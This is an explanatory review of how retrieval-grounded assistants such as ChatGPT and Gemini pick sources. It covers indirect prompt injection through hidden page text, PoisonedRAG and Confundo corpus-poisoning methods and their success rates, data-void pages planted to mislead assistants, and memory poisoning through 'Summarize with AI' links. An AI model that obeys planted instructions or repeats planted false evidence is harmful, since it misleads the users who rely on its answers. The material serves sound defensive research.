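# Source coverage and manipulation risk in retrieval-grounded AI assistants

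## How a retrieval-grounded assistant builds an answer, and what source coverage means

A retrieval-grounded assistant is an AI assistant that fetches documents when a user asks a question and writes its answer from them. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok work this way when they search the web, and many companies run similar assistants over their own files. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model's training data ends at some date and includes little private material. Retrieval supplies recent and private text without retraining, and it lets the assistant link to its sources.

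The same arrangement gives outsiders some influence over the answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 135 works on the security of these systems. In their view, the central problem is that an attacker can steer the output by changing the outside material, without access to the model or to what the user types. Planted content is text that someone places in a retrievable source to change an assistant's answers. Its influence depends on the steps between question and answer, and on what else the assistant reads.

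### One question, step by step

An OpenAI help page about ChatGPT search gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a receptor on certain immune cells.

The system first determines whether to search. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may determine that current web information would improve the response. It then turns the request into queries, retrieves results and generates an answer with links. Without a search, the model answers from its training data, and there are no sources to count. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about US home internet service to the programming interfaces (APIs) of three assistants over 90 days, and 30.8% of ChatGPT's answers had no citations.

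If the model searches, it first rewrites the question. The researcher's sentence might become "CCR8 antibody trial results 2026" and a few variants. Chen and Koudas could observe real rewrites because OpenAI's API returns them. ChatGPT wrote about four keyword-style queries per question and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand that the user had not named to 28%. Of all the queries from two runs on the same day, only 2.7% appeared in both runs. For cited pages, the figure was 15%. Anyone who wants the assistant to find a particular page therefore has to target queries that change from run to run.

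A search provider or a document index then returns candidates. For company documents, software has usually split the files into passages beforehand and stored an embedding for each one, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The query is also converted to an embedding, and the index returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Web search also uses similarity of meaning. In Chen and Koudas's data, a page's place in ChatGPT's list correlated more with similarity of meaning (0.20) than with shared keywords (0.08), though both correlations are low and most of the ordering came from signals they could not see. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% did not appear in Google's top 50 for the same queries.

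A ranker orders the candidate passages and sends the top k to the language model, where k is a number set by the designers. Developers using OpenAI's API can request a low, medium or high amount of search context, but OpenAI notes in its developer documentation that the setting does not guarantee a particular number of sources. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page, look for a phrase in it and search again based on what they have read, so the final set of passages may come from several rounds of searching.

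The model writes the answer from this material, and the system attaches citations. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its own search ranked first, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Position alone explains part of this decline. When Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when that source came last. The model behind Gemini showed no such effect.

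All 22,315 of the pages that ChatGPT cited in these runs were pages its search had returned. A page therefore has two hurdles to clear, which Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, writes as a product:

P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(cited, given retrieved)

If a page comes first in half of all runs and does not appear in the others, it would be cited in roughly 0.5 × 0.438, or 22%, of runs, based on the figures above. Tannenbaum calls the first factor "exposure", which also includes any filtering between the search and the model. Two assistants that would cite the same pages when given the same set to read can still cite quite different pages, because their searches expose different ones.

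Chen and Koudas tested small models (GPT-5.4 nano in ChatGPT's case) on commercial questions through an API. The consumer app may behave differently, and a question about cancer drugs may well draw on a different mix of pages.

### Retrieved, cited, used or merely listed

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) classifies retrieved pages by what appears in the answer. A page is *cited* when the answer includes both its content and a link to it. It is *used* when the answer includes the content, perhaps in paraphrase, without the link. It is *listed* when the answer includes only the link, and *absent* when it includes neither.

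Guerra and colleagues published one page on each of 56 topics about which little reliable material existed, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The assistants cited the planted page in 28.6% of cases, used it without a link in 1.0% and only listed it in 1.4%. When they used the planted text, a reader could therefore nearly always have seen where it came from.

That may not carry over to topics with plenty of material, where the assistant reads far more pages than it cites. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the difference between relevant pages visited and pages cited the "attribution gap". In logs from March and April 2025, Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. The products have changed since then. A visited page may also have contributed nothing to the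 answer, so the gap is an upper limit on how many of the logged pages were used without being cited. The logs may be incomplete too. GPT-4o showed almost no gap, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to OpenAI trimming the record.

Developers can now see more of an assistant's sources than users can. OpenAI's API has a field that lists every URL the model consulted, often more than it cites. The Sources button in the ChatGPT app shows both cited sources and other relevant links, according to OpenAI. Developers using Grok can turn off inline citations. xAI says the remaining annotations list sources that came up during the search but don't link them to specific passages in the answer.

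A citation is imperfect evidence because the linked page may not support the statement beside it. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) therefore treats the selection of a page and its influence on the text as separate quantities. An answer can also name brands that no cited page mentions. Chen and Koudas found this for 46% of the brands that ChatGPT named unprompted. They attribute it to the model's memory, though ChatGPT could have taken some of the names from pages it read but did not cite.

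### Who can write to the store

What an assistant reads matters partly because of who could have written it. Assistants draw on three main kinds of store.

| Store | Who can add text | What usually stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | Anyone who can publish a page or post on a forum or wiki | Search ranking, moderators |
| Company documents | Staff with editing rights; indirectly, outsiders whose files the company takes in, such as suppliers and job applicants | Access permissions, checks before indexing |
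| A person's mail and files | Anyone who knows the address; anyone who can share a file with that person | Spam filters, sharing settings |

A mailbox feels private because few people can read it, yet almost anyone can put text into it. A company's document store is harder to reach from outside, but it often holds material that came from outside the company. Most published attacks start with this kind of write access. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers mainly concern material that an attacker inserts before retrieval.

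Web pages also differ in who can edit them. In the home-internet study, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the internet providers' own sites. Strangers cannot easily edit those pages, but the providers have a stake in the answer. Gemini sent 83% of its citations to third-party sites, and 13% to Reddit alone, where anyone with an account can post. Reddit threads and wiki pages are user-generated content, meaning that members of the public can write or edit them. A deployer (an organisation that offers a vendor's assistant to its own staff or customers) can limit which sites the assistant uses. OpenAI's API, for example, accepts a list of up to 100 permitted sites or up to 100 blocked ones.

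### What source coverage counts

Source coverage is the number of independent sources an answer is based on. It is different from the number of links under the answer, which people often use to judge it. Suppose the CCR8 answer has ten links: six to a drug-industry news site, two to a manufacturer, one to a journal and one to a patients' forum.

The number of links is ten. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines a citation as a reference to one specific URL, so six articles on the same news site count as six citations. The number of citations depends heavily on the product and how it is run. In June 2026, Tannenbaum, who sells marketing software, asked ChatGPT a handful of questions about such software and counted 17.8 cited URLs per prompt. Chen and Koudas counted 2.0 per answer that summer, using a small model through the API.

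Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found that six AI search engines gave on average 4.3 URLs from 3.4 domains per response, while Google and Bing gave 10.3 URLs from 7.3 domains on their first pages. On average, then, some of the links in an AI response lead to the same site.

Independence is harder to establish. If the news site's six articles all rework the manufacturer's press releases, then eight of the ten links lead back to one company. Shared ownership is easier to check than a common origin. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), for example, looks for domains that belong to the AI platform's parent company or have close ties to it. But checking ownership won't reveal a common origin behind two separately owned sites, so someone has to compare the texts.

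It also matters who has write access to each site. One of the four sites is a forum. If the assistant added five more forums, it would show more links and more sites, but one person with five new accounts could have written every added post.

### The effective number of sources

A plain count of sites treats the one with six citations and the one with a single citation alike. The effective number of sources corrects for this. Take each site's share of the citations, square the shares, add them up, and divide 1 by the total:

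N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The CCR8 answer has ten citations to four sites, whose shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares of these shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42, so the effective number of sites is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. This means the citations are as concentrated as if they were split evenly among 2.4 sites. If the ten citations went to ten different sites, the squares would add up to 0.1 and the effective number would be 10.

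The sum in the denominator is the chance that two citations, drawn at random with replacement, point to the same site. Economists use this sum, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. Tannenbaum applied its reciprocal to all of ChatGPT's citations from one day of his test, which covered 155 domains, and got an effective number of 60.6 domains.

The measure can give different results for a single answer and across many, because an assistant might cite ten sites every time and always the same ten. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, designed their version for this case. They calculate the chance that one outlet drawn from each of two answers is the same, average that chance over pairs of answers, and divide 1 by the average to get the effective number. An assistant that returns the same ten outlets to every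 question scores 10, however many questions one asks. A score of 100 means that the answers overlap as much as if the assistant had drawn its outlets evenly from a pool of 100. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports a real example of the difference. On Chinese queries, Baidu's AI answers showed 15.0 sites each and Google's 18.6, but Baidu's most frequent site took 27.1% of the total and Google's 6.6%.

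The result also depends on what counts as a single source. If the drug-news site and the manufacturer in the CCR8 example had the same owner and were counted as one source, their combined share would be 0.8, the squared shares would sum to 0.66, and the effective number of sources would fall from 2.4 to 1.5.

The measure fails when content is copied. Ten sites that reprint one press release score the full 10, although the answer rests on one source. Tannenbaum warns that different addresses may carry duplicate, syndicated or translated text, and suggests grouping pages by content before comparing them, but he has not yet done this. A high effective number therefore shows that citations are spread out, but not that the sources are independent or that an attacker would find them hard to write to.

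This limitation matters to the dispute over whether wider coverage protects an assistant against planted content. One view is that narrow sourcing makes an assistant more vulnerable, because a planted page competes with few others. The opposing view is that a wide search gives an attacker more places to put text, and that the model may repeat the planted claim regardless of what else it has read.

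Some vendors, the companies that build and run the assistants, classify the repetition of planted content as intended behaviour. They argue that the product found a page and reported it, so they are not obliged to issue a security fix. Their critics call it a vulnerability and expect the vendor to repair it.

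## How planted content reaches the answer

Suppose a drug company wants ChatGPT to tell the biotech researcher that a competitor's CCR8 trial has stopped, although it is still recruiting patients. The false statement is easy to write, but the company also has to get it into something the assistant reads, such as a web page or a forum thread. The search then has to return that page for whatever queries the assistant writes, and the passage has to rank among the top k that go to the language model. Finally, the model has to use the passage, even if others contradict it.

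### The chances multiply

An attack that fails at any of these points fails altogether, so its overall chance is a product:

P(success) = P(placed) × P(retrieved, given placed) × P(kept by the ranker, given retrieved) × P(used, given kept)

The attack success rate is the share of runs in which planted content produces the answer the attacker wanted. Suppose the company's page is already online, the passage reaches the model in 60% of runs, and the model repeats the claim in half of those. The attack success rate is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If the company instead posts on a forum whose moderators remove half of such posts before anyone asks, the rate falls to 15%.

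Each factor depends on the ones before it. A page about an obscure topic is easier to retrieve because few other pages cover the topic, and the model may also be more likely to use it because nothing contradicts it. Multiplying a retrieval rate from one experiment by a usage rate from another can therefore give a misleading result.

The formula also helps interpret published success rates. Researchers often put the planted text straight into the database, which sets the first factor to 1, while an attacker on the open web has to get it there first. But even a low success rate can mislead many people. At 30%, about 300 of every 1,000 people who ask the question get the false answer.

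### Instructions and false evidence

Planted content comes in two forms. Indirect prompt injection contains instructions, which the model follows as if the user had given them. False evidence contains only claims, which the model repeats as fact. The drug company could hide a line on its page telling AI assistants to describe the competitor's trial as over, or it could falsely report in a news item that the trial is over.

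The Guardian, a British newspaper, tested hidden instructions and hidden fake reviews on ChatGPT's search feature in December 2024, going by the date of the OECD's incident entry, *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* (2024). The paper built a fake product-review page and asked ChatGPT about a camera that appeared on it, according to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* describes three tests. On a control page, ChatGPT returned a normal summary. When the testers added hidden instructions to review the product favourably, the answer was always entirely positive, even when the page also had negative reviews. In the third test, they hid glowing fake reviews on the page without any instructions, and the summary was again positive.

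The testers told ChatGPT which site to read, so they bypassed the search and ranking and measured only what the model did with a page it was given. No second site contradicted that page. Search Engine Journal guesses that Bing, which it says ChatGPT search was based on, would have left pages with hidden text out of its index, though a site can also show a crawler different content from what people see. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that it used a "variety of methods" against malicious sites, according to The Star (2025), but did not directly address the hidden text. The product has changed a great deal since then, so the result does not show how ChatGPT handles such pages today.

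False evidence is harder to filter out than instructions. A filter for prompt injection can look for text addressed to an assistant, such as orders or requests to disregard other material. A false statement such as "The trial stopped in May" contains no such text and looks like what the assistant was searching for. To reject it, the filter would need access to information showing that the trial is still running.

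*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tested a detector that caught overtly inserted text with an F1 score of 96.8%. F1 combines the share of planted texts found with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector missed nearly all of the changes when the experimenters altered facts in place, for example by swapping one name for another. Neither adjusting its thresholds nor retrieving more passages helped. The paper concludes that detecting these changes would require outside knowledge, such as a database of facts.

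Filters that look for odd or clumsy writing can also miss planted text. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, note that planted text from a language model is often more fluent than genuine web text. Xu and colleagues call this a "signal mismatch" because many defences rely on planted text standing out, while newer attacks produce text that blends in with the content around it.

Bin Munir and colleagues also try a check against the model's own knowledge. The model answers the question without any documents, and the filter drops passages that strongly contradict that answer. If the model is not confident, the filter keeps the passage. This exception is sensible because the filter would otherwise discard genuine news. But the check offers little protection for a question about last week's trial results, because the model has no earlier answer to compare with the passages.

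### PoisonedRAG: text already in the store

Later work on false evidence usually starts from the experiment in *PoisonedRAG*, in which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) reduced the attack to two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the planted text to be among the top k texts retrieved for the target question. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's answer when it sees that text alone. They reasoned that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others.

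The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts. A language model wrote one part, a passage of about 30 words supporting the wrong answer. They tested each passage and requested another if it failed, needing fewer than three attempts on average. The other part was the target question. An attacker who knows which retrieval software the system uses can tune that part to make the text more likely to be found, but this changed the results little in most cases.

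In one study, researchers selected 100 factual questions from each of three standard collections and, for each question, chose a wrong answer for the system to give. They then planted five texts per question in databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the selected questions from the three collections. Across eight models, the success rates for this simple version of the attack ranged from 88% to 99%.

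Texts that met only one condition almost always failed. Text that only repeated the question filled all the retrieved places, but its success rate was between 2% and 6%. The search never returned text optimised only to sway the model, and the success rate was 1% or 2%. Zou and colleagues also planted instructions that included the target question and ordered the model to give the wrong answer. These succeeded for 62%, 93% and 71% of the questions in the three collections. They succeeded less often than false evidence did, partly because the search returned fewer of the instruction texts in two of the collections.

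The headline figures come from an easy setting for the attacker. The system passed five passages to the model, and there were five planted texts for each question. In the first collection, 96% of what the model read was planted, so it had hardly any genuine evidence to weigh against the false claim. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five passages were planted:

| Planted texts among the five | Success rate, first collection |
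|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |

A single planted text alongside four others succeeded almost half the time. If each planted text had an independent 48% chance of success, at least one would succeed 73% of the time with two texts and 86% with three, which is close to the later rows. The match may be a coincidence, since each added planted text also replaced a genuine one.

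The scoring also slightly overstated the attack's success. It counted any response that contained the attacker's answer, even when the model added that this was true only "in an alternate universe". When the researchers read the responses themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on the first collection fell from 97% to 92%.

Later work has varied the number of planted texts and the number of passages given to the model. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. Bin Munir and colleagues kept five planted texts but passed 50 passages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Without a defence, the attack succeeded for 67%, 87% and 64% of questions from the same three collections. Zou and colleagues had measured 92%, 98% and 89% for GPT-3.5 with five passages. The two set-ups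 differ in other ways, so the extra passages may not explain the whole drop.

### Confundo: what document processing does to an attack

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that these success rates exaggerate the danger to working systems. Such systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, which can break up the planted text. Earlier tests often used documents too short to need splitting. Most attacks also target one exact wording of a question, while users phrase questions in their own way.

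In tests by Hu and colleagues, rewording the question reduced the success of earlier attacks by a further 40–50%. Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller drop, from 97% to 87% in the first collection, but they planted five texts for five retrieval places, whereas Hu and colleagues planted one text and passed three chunks to the model. Rewording also matters on the web, because an assistant's own queries change from run to run.

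Confundo attempts to make the attack work under these conditions by training a small language model to write planted texts. It scores each draft in a simulated assistant. A draft scores higher if several retrieval methods find it and a stand-in model then gives the attacker's answer. The draft must also work for paraphrases of the question. Confundo also cuts each draft at a random point and scores the piece that works better, so the writing model learns to produce text that still works when a chunk boundary splits it. Fluent drafts earn extra credit because they are harder to detect.

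On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Meta's Llama 3 answering, Confundo succeeded in 88% of cases and the best earlier attack in 54%. Its planted texts averaged about 31 words, against 115 for that rival. Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the training one at a time and reported retrieval and success separately. Dividing the second by the first gives a rough estimate of how often the model used the text once it had been found:

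| Version of Confundo | Retrieved | Succeeded | Used if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Without retrieval training | 66% | 61% | 92% |
| Without pipeline training | 91% | 59% | 65% |
| Without fluency training | 93% | 72% | 77% |

Without retrieval training, the search missed a third of the planted texts, but the ones it found were just as effective. Without pipeline training, which prepares the text for the conditions of a working system, the search still found most of the planted texts, but they changed the model's answer less often. Evidently, a fragment can match the words of a question without containing enough of the claim to change the answer.

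Common defences lowered the complete version's success rate but did not stop the attack. Reordering the retrieved passages with a second program brought the rate down to 78%. Rewording the question alone left it at 81%, while rewording both the question and the passages brought it down to 73%. The attack also worked on models not used in the training, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, at rates between 86% and 92%.

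These tests still use a document store that already contains the attacker's document. Hu and colleagues did not have to get a page into a live search engine's results, so their 88% covers only the later factors in the formula. They also suggest that site owners could use planted text to keep assistants from reusing their pages. They hid such text in the code of a made-up academic's homepage. An assistant could answer 40 questions from the original page but only two of them from the protected one.

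### Ways into the store

On the open web, the simplest route is to publish a page about something nobody else has covered. A topic with little or no reliable material is called a data void. A new page in a data void has almost no competition, which explains why assistants cited so many of the pages Guerra and colleagues planted. But someone has to ask about the topic, so an attacker can look for neglected questions that people already ask, or invent a product name and promote it.

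An attacker can post on a site that the assistant already cites and benefit from that site's place in the results. A thread that appears repeatedly in answers is especially valuable. However, moderators may delete the post, and other users may contradict it in replies. Microsoft (2026) warns that an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may also trust comments that strangers leave there, but gives no measurements of how often this happens.

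Editing an existing page can be even less noticeable, because the page keeps its address and most of its text. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Their attack on a chatbot built from 21 million Wikipedia passages succeeded for 94% to 100% of questions. However, they added passages to a 2018 copy, so Wikipedia editors had no chance to revert them. An edit that changes only a date or a name resembles the in-place changes that the detector in *Trustworthy RAG* missed.

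A private store holds fewer documents that might compete with the planted one. An employee can add a false report directly. An outsider can send an e-mail or a job application and wait for the assistant to read it. Because the assistant can also read confidential material, a planted instruction can steal data as well as change an answer. Researchers have found flaws of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot.

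### Instructions saved to memory

Some assistants store facts and preferences from one conversation and use them in later ones. If an attacker gets a sentence into that memory, the assistant may use it weeks later without having to find and rank the attacker's page again. It also treats the sentence as the user's own preference.

Microsoft lists three ways that planted content can reach an assistant. A document, e-mail or web page can contain a hidden instruction that the assistant follows while reading it. Someone can persuade a user to paste in a prompt that changes the assistant's memory. Or a user can click a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in. In the last two cases, the prompt arrives in the user's own message, so a filter that inspects only retrieved pages would miss it.

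Microsoft's researchers found companies using the third method for marketing and call this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A website's "Summarize with AI" button links to a prompt telling the assistant to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers reviewed AI-related links in e-mail traffic for 60 days and identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Their summary gives the number as "over 50", across 14 industries including finance and health.

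All of these companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts went further than asking for trust and put whole passages of advertising copy into memory, in effect planting false or at least one-sided evidence. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made code package and website plugins, which their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

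The figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many of them changed an assistant's memory or a later recommendation. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. Microsoft has a commercial reason to understate the problem, because it sells Copilot, and to overstate it, because it sells the security software it recommends for finding these links. The sample came from e-mail, so it provides no estimate of how many websites carry such buttons.

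## The view that narrow sourcing is the weakness

On this view, the easiest answers to change are those that rest on one or very few sources. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks an assistant whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. A seller made up the name, so the only pages about Ulvexa are the seller's own, and no paediatrician has heard of it to contradict them. The seller needs to get only one page into the search results for the parent to read a fluent answer that looks much like one based on fifty medical sites.

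A list of search results would have given the parent some clues, such as a few odd blogs and no pages from a hospital or health agency. The assistant's answer usually links to the planted page, but the link does not show that the search found nothing else.

### The majority model

Suppose each source has a 20% chance of carrying the attacker's claim, and the assistant gives the answer that most of its sources support. Using five sources instead of one would then cut the chance of a corrupt answer from 20% to 5.8%. With five sources, at least three have to carry the claim. There are ten ways to pick three sources out of five, so the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12%. The chance of four is 0.64% and of five 0.03%.

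For an odd number of sources n, each corrupt with probability p, the formula is

P(corrupt answer) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k sources out of n.

| Sources | Corrupt sources needed | Corrupt answers if p = 0.2 | Corrupt answers if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% | 68.3% |
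| 9 | 5 | 2.0% | 73.3% |

The attacker also needs five pages instead of one. But the last column shows that the benefit reverses when each source is more likely than not to be corrupt. This can happen with a topic like Ulvexa. If the seller wrote most of the pages about it, an assistant that reads nine of them is no safer for the parent.

The model assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that one corrupt source doesn't make the others more likely to be corrupt. But websites copy each other, and an attacker who has written one page can write four more. If all nine sources copy a single original half the time and are independent otherwise, the answer is corrupt 11% of the time instead of 2%.

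It also assumes that the assistant follows the majority. If a single corrupt source were enough to change the answer, every added source would raise the risk. Zou and colleagues' result falls between these extremes. One planted text among five passages changed the answer 48% of the time, whereas a majority rule would have ignored it if all five passages addressed the question. The other four may not all have done so, though, and a passage that doesn't address the disputed claim can't count against the planted text. An assistant can therefore read five sources and still have only one that bears on the question.

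### Five ways to find or make a data void

The narrow-sourcing view applies most directly to data voids. Golebiewski and boyd described these gaps in a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society, when the concern was ordinary search engines. They identified five strategies for exploiting them, which Guerra and colleagues adapted for AI assistants:

| Strategy | How the gap arises | Example from web search | False story in the assistant study |
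|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search before reliable reports exist | False claims about who carried out the 2017 Sutherland Springs shooting | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red |
| Strategic new terms | Someone coins a phrase and publishes the only pages about it | "Crisis actors" | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" |
| Outdated terms | Publishers drop a term that people still search for | "Social justice", which its opponents redefined | "Heart balm actions", an old kind of lawsuit, revived for pregnant women |
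| Fragmented concepts | Different words for one subject bring up different pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" | Two-factor authentication under the name "dual-proof login" |
| Problematic queries | Reliable sites do not address a loaded question | "Did the Holocaust happen?" | Governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas |

All five depend on people using the right words. An attacker can encourage this, for example by praising Ulvexa in a parents' forum and urging others to look it up. But someone who asks which supplements are safe for children, without naming Ulvexa, would probably never see the seller's page.

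### Fifty-six planted pages

Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested whether one page is enough to mislead an AI assistant. Two of them drafted 90 false stories about business, health, law, politics and technology. The others discarded stories that could do harm or did not create a real information void, leaving 56. The team asked ChatGPT about 23 of these before publishing anything, so it had no page to find. ChatGPT denied 17 of the stories and related the other six to something real, making unsupported claims about three of those six.

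The team then used ChatGPT to write one page of 700 to 1,000 words for each story. They put 20 pages on a website more than six years old, which Google indexed automatically. They put the other 36 on new sites hosted on GitHub Pages. They submitted 21 of these pages to Google by hand and left search engines to find the other 15.

After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro about every story in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. This gave 504 answers, and the planted page was cited, used or listed in 156 of them, or 31%. The results depended heavily on where the page was:

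| Assistant | Established site | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |

Excluding pages that nobody submitted, the success rate is 42.3%. An attacker with no established website could still reach 29% of answers with a new site and a manual submission. A single page can therefore be enough if the assistant's search can find it.

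Breaking-news stories had the best odds of success, about 3.6 times the average, and problematic queries had the worst, at 0.29 times. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search favours recent pages and that loaded questions may trigger the assistants' safeguards, but they tested neither explanation. Results also varied widely between individual stories. All nine answers about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi cited the planted page, while none of the nine about 5G towers did.

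The team had also tested generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or repeat it. They gave 46 pages features that earlier analysis had linked to retrieval or citation, such as statistics, a summary near the top and links to reputable sources, and left these features out of the other ten. The features made no detectable difference, and the team could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds. With so little competition, the attacker apparently gains more from placing a page well than from optimising it.

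### What the user can do about it

Tone made little difference to whether the planted page appeared. It appeared for 34% of excited questions, 31% of neutral ones and 28% of sceptical ones. Overall rates were also similar across assistants, at 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

With only 56 stories, Guerra and colleagues could rule out that any tone or assistant doubles or halves the odds of success compared with the average for its group, but in some cases they could not rule out a change by a factor of 1.5. A sceptical tone could therefore still cut the odds by a third, which would lower a success rate of 31% to about 23%. It is unlikely to halve them, which would lower the rate to about 18%.

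The assistants also differed by type of site, which the overall figures do not show. On the established site, Gemini's answers included the planted page in 47 of 60 cases and ChatGPT's in 23 of 60, although both were tested on the same stories. On the new sites that the team had submitted to Google, ChatGPT's answers included the planted page more often, in 27 of 63 cases compared with 9 of 63 for Gemini. The team's statistical model did not account for this interaction between assistant and site, so the claim that "model choice does not matter" holds only for the average over this particular mix of pages.

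Sceptical questions did bring more warnings. Of the 149 answers that cited or used planted content, 40 (26.8%) added a caveat, such as a note that no official source confirmed the claim. The share was 41% for sceptical questions, 25% for excited ones and 16% for neutral ones, so someone who simply asks for information is the least likely to be warned. Of all 504 answers, 22% cited or used planted content with no caveat. This figure is better than the 31% figure as an estimate of how often a reader might be misled.

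A user who has picked up more of the attacker's vocabulary is at greater risk. When the team added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, ChatGPT's rate rose from 29% to 39% and Gemini's from 32% to 39%. Asking the assistants to prioritise newer discussions raised the rate slightly for Gemini and Sonar Pro but did not change it for ChatGPT.

The study makes a strong case that a single page can change an answer when nothing else covers the topic. It has no comparison group of well-covered topics, so it cannot measure how much of the success came from the lack of competing sources. Guerra and colleagues say a fair comparison is hard to make because success already varies so much among topics with no other coverage. They also call their results a lower bound, since a real campaign could publish many pages that appear to confirm each other.

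### Kremlin-linked sites: gaps or seeding?

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Kremlin-linked websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard attributed this to "LLM grooming", flooding the web with falsehoods so that they enter a model's training data or search results.

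In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether flooding or data voids better explained references to Pravda sites in LLMs' answers. They reasoned that successful flooding would produce such references in answers to many kinds of question, whereas data voids would produce them only for questions that reliable outlets had not covered.

They wrote or borrowed 13 prompts based on false Kremlin claims. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that major media had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, with specific names and places. On 22 April 2025, they put the prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern. They ran each chatbot four separate times in each city, which gave 416 answers.

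Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, and only four of those used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Of the other 30, about two-thirds described the claims as unverified or connected them to disinformation, while a third presented the Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports". NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34 references, the team's own obscure prompts produced 20, and prompts about the three widely debunked claims produced none.

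The pattern fits the narrow-sourcing view well, though it comes from very few questions. Apart from Gemini, the chatbots gave nearly the same verdicts each time, so the total of 416 overstates how much information the repeated runs add. The view also explains the references to Pravda better than it explains the repetition of false claims. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, while Copilot supplied nearly all the Pravda links. Most of the false answers must therefore have come from other web pages or from the model's memory. Alyukov and colleagues think the models probably did not invent the false claims, because several chatbots made the same errors, but they did not test this.

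Sadeghi (2025), NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, presents the company's view in *AI and Data Voids*. She agrees that the problem is worst where reliable coverage is thin. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the heavily reported massacre in Bucha, all except the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek correctly described it as a Russian atrocity. But she disagrees about the cause, arguing that Russian operations deliberately fill the gaps in coverage and intend the chatbots' errors.

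Sadeghi gives the example of Jepp Hansen, whom Russian state media described as a Danish F-16 instructor who died in an attack on Ukraine in January 2025. Denmark's defence command said it had no such instructor. The name appeared almost nowhere else online, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Sadeghi also quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, who told a meeting in Moscow that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His statement is evidence of intent, but he has an obvious reason to exaggerate his influence.

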